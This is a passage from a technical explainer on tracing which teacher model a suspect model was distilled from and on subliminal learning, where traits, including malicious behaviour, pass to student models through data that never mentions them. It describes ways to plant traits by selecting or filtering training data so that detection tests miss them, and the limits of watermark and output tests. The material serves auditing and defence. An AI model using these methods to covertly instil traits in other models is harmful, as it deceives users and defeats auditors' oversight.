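4. Average these differences for each candidate and rank the candidates.

In symbols, candidate k's score on probe x is

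f_k(x) = L_suspect(y_k | x) − L_reference(y_k | x)

where y_k is the candidate's answer and L is the average log-probability per token. TRACE uses the same subtraction to find a parent, but applies it to training examples instead of candidate teachers' answers.

Suppose the vendor's model gives candidate A's answers an average log-probability of −0.90 and candidate B's −0.60, while the declared base gives them −1.30 and −0.75. The vendor's training raised A's score by 0.40 and B's by only 0.15, so A is the more likely teacher. B's answers score higher under the vendor's model because they were already easier to predict before that training.

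Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students from three known teachers and tested each student against four candidate teachers. Their method identified the teacher every time, even when the probes were programming questions and the training data was mathematics. Without the subtraction, the suspect's probabilities identified the teacher only about 10% of the time when the probes were mathematical. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the true teacher to rank first.

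They then tried the method on seven public models, six that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one, s1.1-32B, that other researchers had trained on R1's answers. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven models, on two separate sets of probes. This is good evidence that the method works when the training data is unknown, although all seven models have the same teacher.

Accuracy fell to zero when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers and left out the reasoning before them. On one set of probes, R1 wrote 5,086 words on average with its reasoning and 284 without. Its seven students had learned to write the long version, so the final answers alone were a poor sample of what they had learned from. The method has difficulty when a student has learned from reasoning that the investigator can't obtain, as may happen with commercial models that show only a summary.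 It can still work when the teacher never writes out its reasoning, as with Llama-3.3-70B, whose seven students it identified correctly.

The teacher is also harder to identify when it was given unusual instructions. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write in a special format during distillation, the method identified the teacher for two of four students. Showing the candidates a few of the student's own answers as examples raised this to three. Accuracy also depends on the reference model. For an instruction-tuned student of GPT-OSS-120B, using a reference model without instruction tuning reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

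### Was there a teacher at all?

One candidate always ranks first, even if none of them was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin δ between the average scores of the top two candidates and compare it with a threshold τ, which they set using students whose teachers they know. Comparing the margin with zero would be too lenient for the same reason as with next-token agreement: given enough probes, even a negligible lead is significant. The test statistic is

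t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

where N is the number of probes and s is the standard deviation of the lead from probe to probe. If the scores are far from a bell curve, a Wilcoxon test replaces this one. The investigator corrects for multiple comparisons by multiplying the p-value by the number of rival candidates, and reports a teacher only if p is below 0.05 on two sets of probes and both point to the same model.

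Suppose the margin is 0.25, the threshold is 0.18 and s is 0.30, with 200 probes. The standard error is then 0.0212, so t is 0.07/0.0212, or 3.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.0006. Ten candidates means nine rivals, and multiplying by nine gives a corrected p-value of about 0.005. If the second set of probes agrees, the investigator can report a teacher.

The threshold is the weak point, because some teachers leave a much stronger signal than others. Of the 19 trained students, Rawat and colleagues detected all 12 whose teachers wrote out their reasoning but only one of the seven taught by Llama. A threshold set on these 19 students classified 86% of their cases correctly, but only 54% of the cases built from the seven public models, barely better than a coin toss. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of R1, they detected six of the seven public models.

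A candidate teacher may also rank high because of what it learned from another model, a difficulty that arose when Rawat and colleagues tried to answer open questions. R1 ranked first for Alibaba's QwQ-32B when they used that model's preview version, released two months before R1, as the reference. The order of release fits distillation from R1. But OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top for R1, so R1's high rank could reflect what it had learned from one of them. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

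### Watermarks placed in advance

A provider can make its model's text easier to trace by watermarking it before anyone copies it. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to assign a number to every possible next token. The model then favors tokens with high numbers. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can check whether high-numbered tokens appear more often than expected.

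Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) found that student models trained on watermarked text pick up a trace of the watermark, an effect they called radioactivity. Their black-box test counts the tokens in the student's text that the watermark key favors. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026) shows that this count misses most students when the favored tokens depend on a longer run of preceding tokens, or when whoever trained the student sampled the teacher's text at a low temperature.

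Their own test, WM-Basin, published in October 2026, looks at how the text would change a model trained on it. The provider generates fresh text from the teacher with the real key and again with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used. It feeds each batch to a small unrelated model, the probe, and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move the probe's weights. It does the same with the suspect's text. Most of each gradient reflects the subject and ordinary language, so the provider removes the 100 main directions found in text from 43 unwatermarked models. It then ranks the keys by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the suspect's:

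p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the decoys. A first-place rank therefore gives p = 0.001.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues tested 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 starting models, all trained on a watermarked teacher's solutions to math problems. The table shows the percentage of these students that each test detected.

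| Preceding tokens used by the watermark | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | WM-Basin, 0.1% | 2024 test, 1% | 2024 test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 79 | 52 | 29 |
| 2 | 78 | 66 | 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 65 | 45 | 7 | 1 |

The false-positive rates hold on average over many possible keys, but a provider has only one. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key falsely flagged 4.3% of text samples from clean models, a tenth of the keys flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged about a quarter. A provider should therefore check its own key against models known to be clean before accusing anyone.

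A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. With a three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried it, but detected over 90% of students when 75% did. Fine-tuning a student further on clean reasoning text cut detection at the 1% level to 1% or 2%, while further reinforcement learning barely affected it. The result also depends on the subject of the prompts. With a one-token watermark, the test flagged all 100 students on problems like those they had trained on, but only one on general chat.

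The insurer can't run this test without the provider's help, because only the provider has the key. The test also works only if the teacher is recent enough for its text to be watermarked. According to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text generated by Claude models released from August 2026 onward.

### When a model names another company

If the vendor's model answers "Anthropic" when asked who made it, that is weak evidence that it learned from Claude. People post chatbot conversations online, so a developer who trains on web pages will collect many sentences in which an assistant gives its name and maker. A model can repeat the most common of these even if its developer never queried that company's models. Several models could easily pick up the same answer independently.

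The insurer can at least ask the declared base the same question, with the same instructions and settings. If the base gives the same answer, the vendor's training didn't introduce it. If only the vendor's model gives that answer, the vendor's data becomes more suspicious, but the answer could still come from scraped conversations in that data. A correct self-description doesn't clear the vendor either, since a few training examples can teach a model a new name.

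Catchphrases have similar weaknesses. Rawat and colleagues found numbered "Step" headings in all 200 Llama-3.3-70B answers they checked, and "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Many people also write this way, and a developer can remove these patterns by asking the teacher for a different format.

### Evidence from account logs

Unlike outsiders, providers can use records of who queried their models as evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. Rawat and colleagues explain that such detection relies on request metadata, links between IP addresses and other signs of shared infrastructure.

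Logs can show that a group of accounts collected a great many answers, and what the answers were, but not whether anyone trained on them or which released model resulted. Output tests can connect a particular model to a teacher's text, but they can't establish who collected the text, or whether it came from the provider or from a public data set. Combining the two would make a much stronger case. A provider could use the logged answers as probes and check whether the accused company's model fits them better than it fits fresh answers from the same teacher to similar questions.

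Outsiders can't check an accusation that rests on private logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic later made a larger claim against Alibaba, which The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts at over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime. He attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and called distillation common practice. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and often legitimate. The dispute over a particular model is about whether its developer trained it on Claude's answers, which the number of exchanges can't establish.

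### Choosing a test

| What the investigator has | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's probabilities for supplied text, an earlier version of it, and candidates' full answers | Reference-based detection | Needs a threshold suited to the teacher |
| Text from the suspect and token probabilities from the teacher | DistillTrace | Tested on image-and-text models; misses two-thirds of students at 1% false positives |
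| Text only | Grammatical patterns | Modest accuracy, and always picks a candidate |
| Text only, with help from a provider that watermarks | WM-Basin | Misses students with little watermarked training text |
| A provider's account logs | Analysis of queries and accounts | Shows collection, not training |

An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can compute its probabilities directly, and so can also use reference-based detection. The insurer has the declared base model and a short list of suspected teachers, so it should ask the vendor for an API that returns the probability of a supplied answer, and use questions about car repairs as one of its two sets of probes.

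If no candidate passes, the insurer can conclude only that none of them stood out. The true teacher may be missing from the list. Rawat and colleagues simulated this by removing the true teacher. The test correctly returned no match for all seven public models when they had set the threshold using other students of R1. When they set it without any students of the missing teacher, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

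A negative result can also be weak evidence when the true teacher is on the list. The test missed six of Llama's seven students. If the insurer had thought it 50% likely that its vendor distilled from Llama, a negative result at that miss rate would lower the probability only to about 46%.

The insurer can find out how informative a negative result is by training its own student. It would fine-tune the declared base on roughly a thousand of the suspected teacher's answers about car repairs, about as many as Rawat and colleagues used, and run the same test on that student. If the test misses this known student, the insurer can conclude very little from its failure to find a teacher for the vendor's model.

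## How a trait passes through data that does not mention it

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it, which is called subliminal learning. Suppose the insurer identifies a teacher that favors the same repair chain as the vendor's model. The vendor might reply that the leaning must have come from somewhere else, because it deleted every mention of the chain from the teacher's answers. Subliminal learning weakens that defense, because the model could have acquired the leaning from the answers that remained.

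### The number experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Most later studies use their procedure, which *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) such as "You love owls", then ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might produce 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest, often about 10,000 examples. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the owl prompt. When the researchers ask for its favorite animal, it often answers "owl".

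For comparison, a control student gets the same training on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the general result for animals in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 0.06% of the control student's answers and about 78% of the answers from the student whose teacher had a pro-Trump prompt.

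More worrying traits can pass the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on number sequences from a teacher with a malicious system prompt. The students gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time, while the model they started from gave none. Cloud and colleagues also found that traits passed through code and written reasoning.

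Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait. Cloud and colleagues used language models as judges, but the models could not tell which animal the teacher favored. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely above chance. But the classifier judges one sequence at a time, while the student trains on 10,000, so a bias too slight to detect in any one sequence could still add up.

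### Why a shared starting point matters

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) partly explains this transfer with a short piece of algebra that applies to neural networks in general. The teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀, and further training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ_T. Let J be the table of derivatives showing how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. If the teacher has not moved far, its outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about J·Δ_T.

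The student now takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size η, its weights move by

Δ_S = η·JᵀJ·Δ_T

To find whether the student moved the same way as the teacher, take the dot product of the two displacements:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η·Δ_Tᵀ JᵀJ Δ_T = η·|J·Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The dot product is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative (JᵀJ is positive semidefinite). This means the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's displacement, whatever the prompts are about. The dot product is zero only if the teacher's new training did not change its outputs on these prompts, to first order.

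In a model with two weights whose output is their sum, J = (1, 1). Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by (0.3, 0.1), which raises the output by 0.4. With η = 0.25, the student's step is 0.25 × 0.4 × (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1). If the tendency to name owls depends only on the first weight, the student gets a third of the teacher's change in that weight by imitating an output unrelated to owls.

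Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in a small image classifier, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes their experiment. The classifier has ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only on images of random noise, learning to match only the teacher's extra outputs. It then recognizes digits far better than chance, although it has never trained on images of digits.

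### What the argument leaves out

The guarantee covers the displacement as a whole, so a particular trait can still move the wrong way. In the two-weight example, suppose a preference for dogs depends on the first weight minus twice the second. The teacher's preference changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, but the student's changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. Li, Ying and colleagues derive a stronger guarantee for the case where the teacher took a single gradient step on one example. In that case, to first order, the student's first step can't make the student worse at what the teacher learned. If the teacher took many steps on many examples, the calculation includes other terms that could make the student better or worse.

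The argument also does not establish how much of a trait passes. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then trained a teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained the student only to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. In a narrow, simple network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher did, but in small convolutional networks, the usual design for images, it almost never made the error. The two tasks apparently depended on separate weights in the convolutional networks, so the digit outputs contained very little information about the clothing error.

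Real training also takes thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, up to a point, and less after that. The argument also depends on both models starting from the same weights. If they start from different weights, the student's J no longer matches the one that describes the teacher's change, and the dot product can have either sign.

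The number experiment is the most awkward case for the algebra because the teacher gets its preference from a system prompt. Its weights are exactly the same as the student's, so Δ_T is zero. The algebra therefore explains fine-tuned teachers more directly than prompted ones, but most of the experiments use prompted teachers.

### Where the signal is and what the student learns

One early proposal was that some numbers are entangled with some animals, so that making "owl" more probable also makes, say, "087" more probable. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed when they trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, those at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving these tokens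 out of training removed the effect. This is good evidence about where the signal is in the data, but it doesn't explain how a few unusual digits produce a preference for owls.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also covers prompted teachers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behavior in a particular way when added to its activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the cat-loving prompt made to the teacher's activations, and found that training had changed the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers, the resulting student acquired almost no preference for cats. When they reset the finished student's activations along its learned direction, more than half of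 the trait disappeared.

The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that students mostly picked up those whose vectors could steer the original model. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and none of them passed. If this holds for commercial preferences, the insurer could test the declared base for susceptibility without training anything.

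Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the expected vector only in some students. When they created the teacher by adding a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector. When they used a prompt, the student acquired the preference just as well, but its activations did not move along the vector. This test is weaker evidence against the single-vector explanation than it seems, because they took their vector from questions about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to pass on the trait when they trained only a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers. A single vector is probably a large part of the mechanism in some models and a small part in others. Blank and colleagues say that it doesn't account for the whole effect.

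In another experiment, Hadley and Gultepe added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. If the numbers carried the trait through their meaning, for example if a model that loves cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have obscured it. The result suggests that much of the signal depends on arbitrary quirks of the weights, which a student can decode only if it has the same quirks. That would help explain why the two models need to be related.

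### Whether low-rank adapters cause the effect

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments, traits transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, where the correction LoRA learns is neither very small nor very large, and did not transfer under full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, although small corrections need larger steps. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the smallest corrections passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the trait strongly.

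The effect therefore does not depend on LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues found that penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also make it easier to produce, even though developers often use these penalties to prevent side effects. Repeating a small data set many times was a poor substitute for new examples. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng suggests that repetition only shows the student the same divergence tokens again.

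Nief and colleagues' results on system prompts matter more in practice. The researchers trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% when tested with no system prompt. If the vendor trained with a system prompt and the insurer tests without it, the insurer could miss most of an inherited preference.

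### Choosing data instead of writing it

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) propose a more general mechanism, log-linearity. They start from evidence that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure:

log p(answer | system prompt s, question x) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(x, answer)

Here ψ(s) is a short list of numbers that depends only on the system prompt, and φ is another that depends only on the question and answer. A prompt that gives the model a love of owls shifts ψ in some direction, and that shift makes many answers slightly more or less probable, including answers about other subjects. If a data set overrepresents the answers that become more probable, training on it shifts the student's ψ in the same direction. The student then behaves a little as if it had the prompt.

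Each example can contribute very little. Liu and colleagues scored each example by how much more probable the biased prompt made it. This score correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the example's immediate effect on the student. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and how far its student had moved toward the trait was 0.77 to 0.85.

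No teacher needs to write the data for this to happen. Aden-Ali and colleagues' method takes an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and scores each pair by how much the biasing prompt s raises the model's preference for the preferred one:

w = [log p(preferred | s, x) − log p(rejected | s, x)] − [log p(preferred | x) − log p(rejected | x)]

If a pair's log-probabilities are −38 and −43 with the prompt and −40 and −42 without it, the gap is 5 with the prompt and 2 without it, so the pair's score w is 5 − 2 = 3. Training the student on the highest-scoring pairs gives it the trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this works even when the student is a different model from the one used for scoring.

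A model could therefore influence the vendor's product by ranking or filtering the product's training examples, and tests for a teacher's writing would not detect it. It is unclear how often this happens by accident. The researchers picked the pairs that best promoted one trait, and a model that ranks answers for quality would select for its own leanings much less efficiently.

These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The one based on divergence tokens explains where the signal is in number data, the one based on steering vectors explains what changes inside some students, and the one based on log-linearity explains how large numbers of weak signals add up. The work on LoRA shows which training choices strengthen the effect. None of them yet predicts how much of a given trait will pass from one given model to another.

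### What teacher and student must share

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which aspects of being "the same model" matter. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or the data itself. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained many students on numbers the teachers generated, with varied settings, and trained matching control students.

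A student counted as a clear case if it gave the target animal a higher probability than *any* control student did. The table shows how often this happened and, for the clear cases only, the median gain over the matching control.

| What teacher and student share | Clear cases (%) | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Everything (same model) | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
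| Data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Everything (same model) | 86 | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not training data | 37 | 2.1 |
| Training data, but not starting weights | 48 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 37 | 2.5 |
| **Across kinds of model** | | |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared start, since every row has far more clear cases than chance would produce, but it is much stronger within the same model. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker rows because they leave out all the students that failed to beat the controls. Of the Pythia students that shared neither starting weights nor data order with their teachers, 81% failed to beat the controls. The rest typically gained less than a point, with rare exceptions, including one gain of 61 points.

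Shared starting weights helped transfer much more than shared data order did in Pythia, but in OLMo they helped no more than shared training data. The digit classifier, where transfer depends entirely on the shared start, is therefore an incomplete guide to language models. Most of these Pythia models have only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after enough training to harm the students' general language ability.

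Tang and colleagues also discovered that some released Pythia models had the same random starting weights, although they were described as having different ones, so the team had to train replacements. An investigator who had relied on the description would have classed related teachers as unrelated.

Tang and colleagues then tested which features of the numbers carry the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, and built new sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. This removes any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection to the prompt. The artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers had removed most of the effect. Evidently some models pick up the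 signal from simple frequencies and others from longer patterns, so no single statistical screen of the data will be reliable.

Their students did not need LoRA or an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Blank and colleagues had thought an adaptive optimizer was essential, but full fine-tuning with plain gradient steps also passed on the trait in Pythia. Feng and colleagues passed it on with plain steps in Qwen too, given enough different examples.

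### Transfer between model families

Larger models show the same contrast between related and unrelated teachers. Feng and colleagues passed a preference between models with different bases, but the effect was weak. Liu and colleagues tried every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. To make transfer between families as likely as possible, they used each student's starting model to select the 10,000 most promising of 40,000 sequences. Students still named owls in only 0.8% to 2.1% of their answers when the teacher came from another family, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% when the teacher was the same model. Qwen and Llama name owls about 1% of the time without this training, so most of the apparent transfer between families may just be this baseline rate.

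Ordinary prose carries traits better than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that favorable views of Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in that text, and human readers and language models could often identify them. A student from a different model family can learn from these traces because they have meaning. They are also easier for an auditor to find than a slight excess of certain numbers.

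On-policy distillation, where the teacher only scores the student's own text, is a more serious exception. Tang and colleagues found that it passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a separate comparison same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher ranked bear-related words among its ten likeliest next tokens over a hundred times as often as the untrained model did. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, removing animal names from the calculation eliminated almost all the transfer. The vendor could therefore archive all the training text and still have no record of the probabilities that carried the trait.

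The strength of transfer can also depend on which model is the teacher. With on-policy distillation, the smallest Pythia passed the preference to every larger version up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little of it from any of them. A teacher that fails to influence a student made from its own base may still influence another model.

### Related traits

The student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favorites chosen from 30 options in each of several categories, then measured how much the probability of every option rose in the student. A teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, another answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. In 508 of those 678, that answer belonged to the same group as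 the favorite, such as similar colors or cities in one region.

Measuring these gains relative to the starting model favors answers that began with tiny probabilities, but Zhao and Zhong found the same overall pattern in the final probabilities. A teacher that prefers one repair chain might therefore produce a student that prefers a similar competitor. An insurer that counted only mentions of the first chain would miss that preference.

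The effect can also reach images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student learned a preference for cats from numbers and then served as the part of an image generator that interprets the user's request. The generator drew cats more often than with the original model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found smaller effects on how models choose between images. One student chose its target animal 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control student. The size of the effect depended on the animal, the model and how the teacher generated the numbers.

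### Uneven reproductions

Some attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a weaker effect in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost none in Ministral. Even in Qwen, students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers were *less* likely than the control student to name those animals. Nobody can now repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service they used.

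Results also differ for the same model. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Liu and colleagues found it for owls, but for four other animals their Llama students named the target less than 1% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe, whose Llama students named the target in almost every answer, used 30,000 examples per teacher and tuned the training settings for each kind of teacher, while Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples. Learning rate and the number of different examples strongly affect transfer, so such choices could explain much of the difference.

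Results vary widely even between runs of the same procedure. Across Liu and colleagues' repeated runs, Qwen students named tigers 16% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered more than the seed used to train the student. If one student fails to acquire a trait, that is therefore weak evidence that the teacher can't pass it on.

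### What an auditor can conclude

Training data that looks clean can still pass on a trait from the teacher model. If the insurer's vendor shows that no training example mentions a repair chain, it has ruled out only the most obvious route. Paraphrasing the examples doesn't reliably prevent the transfer either, since it removed the signal in some experiments but the trait survived in others.

The teachers to check first are those related to the student. For subliminal transfer, generating practice conversations with the declared base, or with the vendor's own previous fine-tune of it, is riskier than copying a competitor's unrelated model, though the vendor may well regard it as safer. An unrelated teacher is less likely to pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it, which fits the earlier case of DeepSeek's censorship failing to reach students built on an American base. The vendor's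 statement that two models are unrelated should be checked against the weights where possible. Even if they are unrelated, the lower risk can't be presumed if the vendor used on-policy distillation or prose that could contain subtle hints.

A related teacher with the same leaning is only a possible source, because many traits did not transfer even under favorable conditions. If the vendor hands over its training examples, the insurer can test whether they pass on the leaning by fine-tuning the declared base on them. It also needs control students trained on the base's own answers to the same prompts. Both groups should be trained with the vendor's adapter rank, learning rate, system prompt and number of different examples, and each should include several runs.

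The insurer should then ask all the students directly which repair chain they recommend, and also ask them everyday questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students that had acquired a preference for an animal answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the preferred animal in ordinary answers.

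## Measuring a trait over several generations

A trait can pass through several models before it reaches the one under investigation. The insurer's vendor might have trained one model on a teacher's answers, used that model to write practice conversations for a second, and used the second to write them for a third. The subliminal learning experiments described so far covered only one step. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey from August, still listed persistence over several steps as a question worth investigating. A month later, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten steps.

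### Two ways to read a trait

The simpler way to measure a trait is to repeat the same behavioral test on every generation. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues asked each model 20 questions three times each. None mentioned owls, and one asked which animal a podcast should cover if it had room for only one. The score was the share of the 60 answers that contained "owl" or a close variant. This count could include answers that mentioned owls without preferring them, so a person and seven language models checked 340 answers. The person agreed with the count every time, and a majority of the models agreed with it on 339.

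The other reading uses activations. Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations away from its base's, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this shift reveals the subject of the training even on unrelated text. To find the direction that corresponds to owls, an investigator needs models known to have the trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three teachers separately to prefer owls and averaged each teacher's shift over a separate set of 20 questions:

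d_r = mean over q of [h(teacher_r, q) − h(base, q)]

Here h(m, q) is the list of model m's activations in one layer at the last token of question q. To judge the lineage that descends from teacher r, they added up the *other* two teachers' shifts and scaled the sum to length 1:

v_r = Σ d_s / |Σ d_s|, summed over every teacher s except r

The internal measure of any model m in that lineage is how far it has moved from the base in this direction:

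π(m, q) = v_r · [h(m, q) − h(base, q)]

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the other two teachers moved by (6, 2) and (2, 4). Their sum is (8, 6), which has length 10, so v_r is (0.8, 0.6). If the lineage's own teacher moved by (7, 4), it scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8. A student that moved by (5, 0) scores 4, half its teacher's value. Cosine similarity would miss part of the decay, because it would be the same for a student that moved by only (0.5, 0).

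The direction leaves out the lineage's own teacher because every teacher has quirks unrelated to owls, which come from its random seed and its particular training examples. Its students could inherit those quirks, and if the direction included them, the resemblance would be counted as evidence of the trait. Leaving one teacher out made little difference here, since each teacher's shift had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the direction built from the other two.

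This precaution doesn't remove changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of the data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 models fine-tuned for different traits and found that the two models in each of the 276 pairs had shifted partly in the same direction. The shared component made up about half of each shift's length. A positive score can therefore come from fine-tuning in general, so the investigator also needs a neutral control lineage.

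### Ten generations of owls

Each teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 90 short exchanges whose answers all named owls. It then continued 30,000 lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that contained anything except digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining answers to make generation one, which wrote the numbers for generation two, and so on. Since every generation started from the same original model, only the filtered numbers passed from one generation to the next.

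| Generation | Answers that name owls | Internal measure as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the teachers) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.575 |

The figures are averages over the three lineages, which ended at 18%, 20% and 25%. The untouched base model never named owls in 300 answers, so the trait clearly survived. The neutral control, which the researchers ran for two generations, had internal readings between −0.95 and 0.13, while the teachers scored 158 to 170 on the same scale.

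The internal figures are for layer 24 of 28. For generation ten, layer 16 gave nearly the same result (0.580) and layer 8 gave a lower one (0.472). Both readings dropped most at the first step, but that step also differed from the others because the teachers had learned from text about owls and every later generation learned from numbers.

### The decay curve

From generation one onward, a power law describes the internal measure closely:

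π_k ≈ π₁ · k^(−0.11)

where k is the generation. Doubling k multiplies the measure by 2^(−0.11), or 0.927, a loss of about 7%. Going from generation 5 to 10 therefore costs the same share as going from 1 to 2, although it takes five steps instead of one. Starting from 0.75, the formula gives 0.75 × 10^(−0.11) = 0.58 for generation ten, close to the observed 0.575. In a harder test, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations only. It predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three, and the observed values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

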